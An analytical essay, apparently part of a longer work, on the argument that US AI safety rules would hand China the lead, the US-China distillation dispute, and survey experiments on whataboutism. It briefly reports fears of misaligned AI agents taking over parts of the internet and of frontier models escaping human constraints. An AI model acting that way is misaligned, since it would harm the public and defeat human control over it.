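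The table's assumption that China continues at full speed may also be too pessimistic. Some Chinese progress probably depends on American progress, through published ideas and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The essay *America First* suggests that coordinated pacing in the United States would therefore slow open models elsewhere too, though it calls this speculation. If a 25% slowdown in the United States also slowed Chinese developers by 10%, then over two years the American lead would shrink by 3.6 months instead of six.

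Export policy probably affects the American lead more than the safety rules do. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Alexander cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling China advanced chips could cut the American computing advantage to about twofold. On his scale, a fall from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by eight to seventeen months, while the safety rules would shorten it by less than a week.

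### Whether China would hold back

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, once argued for waiting until something bad happened before regulating AI. *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 survey of the China argument by Navigating AI Risks, quotes his reason: "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation."

China regulates AI, in some ways more than the United States does. A 2022 regulation requires companies to submit security assessments of their recommendation algorithms to the government. Rules from the same year require labels on digitally altered content. Developers of generative AI must give the government details of how they trained their algorithms and pass safety tests before release. Beijing has also been willing to hurt its own technology companies. Xi Jinping's overhaul of the industry in 2021 cut their market value by about $1 trillion.

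So the claim that China has no rules is false, but the strong argument depends only on the claim that China would not slow the development of its most advanced models. Most of these rules have other purposes. Part of the safety test for generative AI checks whether a model's answers fit socialist values. A government can censor a chatbot strictly and still want its companies to train the most powerful model they can. Thorbecke adds that Chinese regulators dropped some of their most demanding requirements after companies objected.

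Recent statements from Beijing come closer to addressing the dangers that worry American safety advocates. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, called in 2026 for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that the country's economic planning agency promised on 3 November 2026 to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

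That makes it hard to argue that Chinese leaders have never heard of the problem or think it absurd, but it doesn't show what they would do about it. The promised legislation may not pass, and standards may be lax. Fear of losing control may not make officials cautious, since those who expect an intelligence explosion may be even more afraid of coming second. Chinese developers' poor grades in the Future of Life Institute's index are also a reason for concern.

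What China would do also depends partly on what the United States offers. Before the two governments' AI talks in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued that they should begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, because not trying would be more foolish than trying and failing. Opponents of American rules who make the China argument sincerely should support such talks, just as companies that won't pause alone should support a joint pause. The White House took a first step that September by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

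### What losing the lead would cost

Amodei gives two reasons to fear a Chinese lead in AI. He expects developers linked to the Communist Party to risk losing control of AI, which American companies are trying to prevent. He thinks that even if those developers avoid an accident, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never says what the country needs to lead in, by how much or for how long. Turning a better model into drones requires finding minerals, building factories, training engineers and moving equipment. Bauschard also sees a contradiction, because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes, when he discusses China, that it will obey the Chinese state. A very large American lead could itself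 be dangerous if Beijing decided to attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent.

These are good questions to put to anyone who says that losing would be a disaster. They don't show that losing would be harmless, but a reader can think a Chinese lead would be terrible without accepting the argument against a particular rule. That argument depends on how much more likely the rule makes a Chinese lead. Suppose a Chinese victory and a catastrophic AI accident would be equally bad. A rule is then worth having if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than it raises the chance of losing. A rule that causes a week's delay can hardly raise the chance of losing by much, so it needs to lower the chance of an accident only slightly, while a rule that uses up the whole lead has to lower it a great deal.

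Estimates of what the rules would prevent are no more certain than estimates of the lead. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months of his September essay, a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Trump expects nothing like this. Much of the disagreement that people describe as being about China is about what the rules would prevent.

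### Who gains from the argument

AI Now argued in 2023 that technology companies and their allies in national security were using the "AI race" to resist regulation. Its evidence comes from fights over antitrust and privacy law and predates most proposals for AI safety rules. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper on the national-security risks of antitrust bills. Twelve former security officials then signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

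The motive is a reason to check claims that rest on private information, such as how much delay a rule would cause, just as it is with a competitor's criticism. It does not refute the argument, because the size of the American lead does not depend on who cites it.

Inconsistency is more revealing than motive alone. Alexander notes that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules on "race with China" grounds also supported selling advanced chips to China. His example is David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who opposed safety regulation and worked to loosen export controls. Barceló Aspeitia's question applies here. If the lead is so precious that a 1% cost is unacceptable, why is a far larger loss acceptable when a chip company benefits? Supporters of exports argue, for instance, that sales would keep China from developing its own chips. Alexander finds their arguments unconvincing,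 but even if he is right, he has shown only that some people apply the China argument selectively. The charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to someone who opposes both chip exports and a 25% slowdown.

### China as a limit on how far to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei tried to fit the China argument into a plan for slowing down AI progress. First, every leading AI company would match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes coordination difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

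According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks democracies acting alone can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. With a six-month lead, American developers could work 25% slower for two years before losing it. Amodei also wants to widen that lead. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he wants Washington to refuse China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to act against smugglers and against Chinese developers who use foreign data centres remotely.

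The democracies' lead over China may still be too short for a useful slowdown. Amodei writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Democracies that are only months ahead cannot slow down for a year on their own without losing their lead. Either China would have to slow down too, or export controls would have to lengthen the lead, and pursuing one makes the other harder. Beijing objected to Amodei's essay at once, and Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that China would naturally ask what cooperation on safety means while Washington restricts its access to computing power.

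Critics who put the race first think Amodei would give away too much. Leavy calls a slowdown "self-sabotage" and argues that its requirements don't fit open-weight models, because they assume an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong. That conflict is real, but people want checks before release partly because a dangerous open-weight model can't be recalled. Leavy's case is strongest if the only goal is to win, but Amodei argues that a country could win and still lose control of what it had built.

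Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects from the opposite direction. He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks the plan lets the industry regulate itself and that every part of it benefits Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors, while evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill, and may hope for a job there, will end up more like Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Amodei does ask governments to make the access compulsory, which answers part of this objection. But Chinese officials would also care who pays the evaluators and who can dismiss them, since they have little reason to match an American slowdown if they can't trust the people confirming it.

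## Chinese official replies that point to US conduct

On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying the abilities of American models through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. China's Ministry of Commerce replied a day later that American companies do the same with Chinese models. The dispute concerns property and national security more than safety, but the ministry's reply is the kind of whataboutism that also appears in safety disputes.

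### What the agencies alleged

The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to how the companies got the outputs. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the methods as fraudulent accounts, resellers that strip out identifying details, and a grey market of proxies that get around geographic restrictions. The agencies called this "unauthorized access" that violated the American companies' terms of use, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They said the Chinese government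 was "likely" aware of it, but did not say that Beijing had ordered it.

Some of the earliest charges came from the companies whose models were targeted. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) carefully described these as interactions that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts". Anthropic is a competitor and outsiders can't inspect its account records, so its claim needs independent confirmation. The agencies' advisory provides some, but how much depends on whether the agencies had their own evidence. According to Caixin Global (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had championed the investigation.

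### What the ministry answered

China's Ministry of Commerce first replied on 27 July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its own Kimi K3 and threatened sanctions. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the ministry said the accusations "lack any actual evidence". As reasons for doubt, it said that Chinese models had come out very soon after the American ones and that some of them already led the world.

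The point about timing does address the accusation, since nobody can copy a model that doesn't exist yet. But the ministry gave no dates, and a developer can add another model's outputs late in training or take them from an older model. The agencies later alleged that Moonshot had used Claude's outputs for fine-tuning, which comes after the long first stage of training. Leading in one skill, such as the front-end coding the ministry mentioned, also doesn't show that a model learned nothing from Claude.

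The ministry then said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Its September reply, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), added that the companies' own research reports disclosed this. It described distillation as a neutral method used worldwide and called the American position "a textbook example of double standards".

Neither reply mentions the fraudulent accounts or the proxies. The ministry denied that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an "industrial scale", but it didn't say whether any of the six had trained on Claude's or ChatGPT's outputs at all. Arguing both that they didn't do it and that it isn't wrong anyway is consistent, and lawyers often do it, but it leaves readers unsure which claim the ministry would defend if someone produced the account records.

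Chinese state media also attacked the evidence. Chen and Li (2026) wrote in the Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory "provided no evidence". The agencies did say which models each company had targeted and how, which doesn't prove the charge but makes it easier to check or refute. The companies could help most by publishing how they trained their models, but none of the six responded to requests for comment.

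### Whether the cases are alike

American companies do train on Chinese models. *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, reports that Thinking Machines, an American lab, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling. Nvidia has also built some of its Nemotron models on the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, though that is reusing a model rather than distilling it. The comparison is therefore true of at least some companies, but the ministry's stronger words, "many" and "extensive", are harder to check because it named none.

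The cases differ in what the models' owners allow. When DeepSeek released its R1 model, it invited users to "Distill & commercialize freely!" and extended the permission to outputs from its paid service. Moonshot's terms have more conditions. Willison (2026) describes the K2 licence as a standard permissive one with an added paragraph that requires very large commercial products to credit the model. OpenAI's business terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic prohibits this too. Thinking Machines therefore seems to have had permission to distill Moonshot's model, while Moonshot, if the agencies are right, distilled a competitor's model without permission. The agencies' complaint was about the lack of permission.

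The ministry's better argument is that the American terms are themselves unfair. It accused some American companies of abusing their market position through user agreements with "broad geographic restrictions". Breaking an illegitimate rule may not be a serious wrong. But the ban on building competitors also applies to American customers, and Sequoia complains about it on their behalf. The ministry would have to explain why a company must help train its rivals.

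The law is unsettled as well. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that neither country's law clearly defines distillation, and that this was why American companies had lobbied instead of suing. This partly supports the ministry's statement that the charge has no legal basis, but it doesn't settle whether a company may open thousands of accounts under false pretences.

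A closer comparison was available, but the ministry didn't use it in either reply. During the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. According to TechRound, Musk answered that AI companies generally distil one another and that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its models. So an American company apparently did to OpenAI something like what the agencies accuse Moonshot of doing, and the agencies list xAI's Grok among the targets. Musk didn't say how much xAI had distilled or admit to using false accounts, so the two cases may still differ in scale and method. But a government that calls distillation an attack when Chinese companies do it ought to say how it would treat xAI.

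The agencies could reply that China is a special case. Their announcement, reprinted in *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* (Intelligence Community News), warns that better Chinese models strengthen China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks. This may well justify treating Moonshot more severely than xAI. It also changes the charge, by making Moonshot's breach of a user agreement secondary to the objection that China has the capability.

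*Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), a commentary in the state-run China Daily, objects that the US government calls Chinese AI a threat while letting American companies distil Chinese models. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's outputs, an American lab that trains on Kimi is indirectly using Claude's outputs. US officials who regard Chinese models as partly stolen should explain why American companies may profit from them. China's Commerce Ministry can hardly make this argument, though, because it would first have to concede that the models were partly stolen.

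The ministry also cited American companies that opposed sanctions. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face defending distillation. According to Caixin Global, they asked policymakers not to confuse legitimate ways of developing models with unauthorised acquisition of data. The ministry's replies do not make this distinction. The letter is a good argument against a broad ban on distillation, but it is not a defence of the six companies.

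American AI companies are also open to a criticism that the ministry did not make. Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's February complaint to its $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. A company with that history has less standing to complain that others took its work without permission. But the agencies' charge doesn't depend on Anthropic's standing, and OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity.

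The ministry's comparison shows that distillation is not in itself an offence, which the agencies had already conceded. It gives Washington a reason to explain its treatment of American companies, but it does not answer the accusation about accounts and proxies.

One part of the American case does concern safety. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said in an April memo that distillation lets foreign developers "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". Anyone can test this on an open model by checking whether it refuses dangerous requests. The ministry did not address the claim in either reply, and pointing at American distillation would not have answered it.

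### Other replies from Beijing

Some Chinese official replies are plain denials that make no comparison with US conduct, and a reader should judge them on the evidence like any other denial. In Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning answers a question about the advisory on 9 September. She says that she hasn't read the reports, credits China's progress to self-reliance and cooperation, and asks Washington not to make unfounded accusations. The Chinese embassy had earlier called the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

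The Foreign Ministry was much sharper two weeks earlier in a dispute about hacking. On 26 August, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized internet domains used by two hacking platforms. It said Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used the platforms against critical infrastructure. Spokesperson Lin Jian denied the accusation and called the United States "the world's biggest hacking and surveillance empire". In Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026), Lin says Washington has never answered for an NSA attack on China's National Time Service Center.

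This comparison is closer than the one about distillation, because both sides are talking about state hackers and critical infrastructure. If the attack took place, the United States has less standing to condemn such operations. But Lin's claim is also an accusation by one government against another and needs the same scrutiny as the Justice Department's. Even if it is true, it doesn't show who used the seized domains, though it does support Lin's request that both countries follow international rules in cyberspace, provided that China accepts the same obligation.

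On 14 September, the Foreign Ministry answered Amodei's essay on slowing down AI. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Guo attacked the motive and tone of the warning but cited no American misconduct, so his reply isn't whataboutism. A Global Times editorial made the same attack at greater length and called the essay a "Cold War playbook", ABC News reports. The editorial's charge is partly right, because Amodei openly wants to hold China back, but he can want that and still be correct about the danger of losing control of AI.

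State media came closer to a comparison about safety in the Global Times article on distillation. Chen and Li cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had refused to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its newest model before launch. The report is irrelevant to the distillation dispute, but it is fair to raise as a criticism of Anthropic's safety record, especially since Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-level access three days later. Readers can ask Anthropic for an explanation without accepting anything else in the article.

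### What these replies do to public opinion

A comparison can persuade people even when it is a weak argument. Two researchers measured how much such comparisons persuade the American public in a series of survey experiments, the first with 2,452 adults in August and September 2021.

Each participant read two invented news stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave $60 million to a candidate in France's presidential election. In the other, a government held refugees in overcrowded centres, amid reports of violence by guards, and planned to deport them all, including unaccompanied children. The country responsible was Russia, Turkey or Germany, chosen at random. In every version, the United States criticised that country and promised or threatened punishment.

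The researchers then varied the accused government's response. Some participants read that it had no comment, which served as the control, and others read a denial. The rest read one of three whataboutist replies:

- The recent and similar reply cited American interference in at least 23 elections since 2000, or the treatment of migrants at the Mexican border.
- The older but similar reply cited elections between 1946 and 1959, or the internment of Japanese Americans and the return of Jewish refugees to Nazi Germany.
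- The unrelated reply cited the torture of terrorism suspects at Guantánamo and elsewhere.

Participants then rated the American government's behaviour and said whether they supported punishing the other country. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with "no comment".

| American conduct cited | Approval of the US criticism | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Recent and similar | −18 | −10 |
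| Older but similar | −13 | −9 |
| Unrelated | −7 | no significant change |

The public seems to apply something like the fourth of the five questions without prompting, since similar and recent comparisons lowered approval of the American government the most. Even the unrelated reply lowered it somewhat. A drop in approval doesn't mean that people thought the accused country innocent, since someone can believe that Russia bought a French candidate and still dislike hearing about it from the American government.

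Whether the country replying was friendly or hostile made little difference, although the researchers had expected a friendly one to be more persuasive. Approval fell by 21 points when Russia made the reply and by 22 when Germany did, while support for sanctions fell by 12 and 8 points. The effects for Turkey looked smaller, perhaps because participants already knew about its part in the Syrian refugee crisis. The speaker probably matters little because the reply reminds Americans of facts about their own country, which they can accept without trusting the speaker.

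Participants also answered questions about why they approved or disapproved, and one wrote, "Pot calling the kettle black." Doubt that the criticism reflected a genuine commitment to democracy or human rights accounted for nearly a third of the fall in approval. Doubt that the United States was the right country to police others accounted for about 12%, and a belief that the two countries were morally equivalent accounted for about 5%. These shares depend on assumptions about cause and effect, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

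### How to answer one

In January 2022, the researchers ran a second experiment with 3,200 adults, this time including a response from the American government. A spokesperson either dismissed the original reply as a distraction, admitted fault and pointed to reform, or justified American conduct. To justify it in the refugee story, the spokesperson cited as context that the United States had accepted more than 3.3 million refugees since 1975. In the election story, the spokesperson said American interference had been meant to protect democracy.

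In the refugee story, admitting fault and citing reform won back 11 points of approval, and giving the wider context won back 8. Both also restored support for sanctions, but dismissing the reply didn't help. In the election story, no answer made a significant difference.

The researchers suggest that Americans may trust their government more on human rights than on national security. The wording of the replies may also have mattered. In the refugee story, the spokesperson said that the government had investigated complaints and taken measures to improve conditions. In the election story, the spokesperson said only that the government had reviewed its policies and committed to acting in line with democratic values. A listener might reasonably find the first reply more convincing, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the subject.

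Nobody knows how well these numbers apply to AI. The stories were hypothetical and none involved AI. All the participants were Americans judging their own government, and people may react differently to a company or a foreign ministry. Participants also read that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the comparison. Real replies rarely come with that assurance, and Altman's figure for Autopilot deaths didn't. The researchers therefore didn't test the obvious response to a false comparison, which is for the critic to show that it's false.

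When the comparison is true, the results suggest that dismissing it as whataboutism is a poor response. The critic does better to admit what is true and say what has changed since, in enough detail for others to check. This also addresses listeners' main doubt, which is whether the critic is sincere. A critic that has changed nothing would do well to start by changing its conduct, since older misconduct did less damage in the experiment. The critic could also let someone with a cleaner record make the criticism, though the researchers didn't test this.

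The critic then has to return to the original charge. An American official answering the Commerce Ministry could grant that distillation is normal and that American companies train on Chinese models, which DeepSeek's and Moonshot's licences allow. The official could also say what the government will do if xAI broke OpenAI's terms. The ministry would still have to explain the fraudulent accounts and the proxies.
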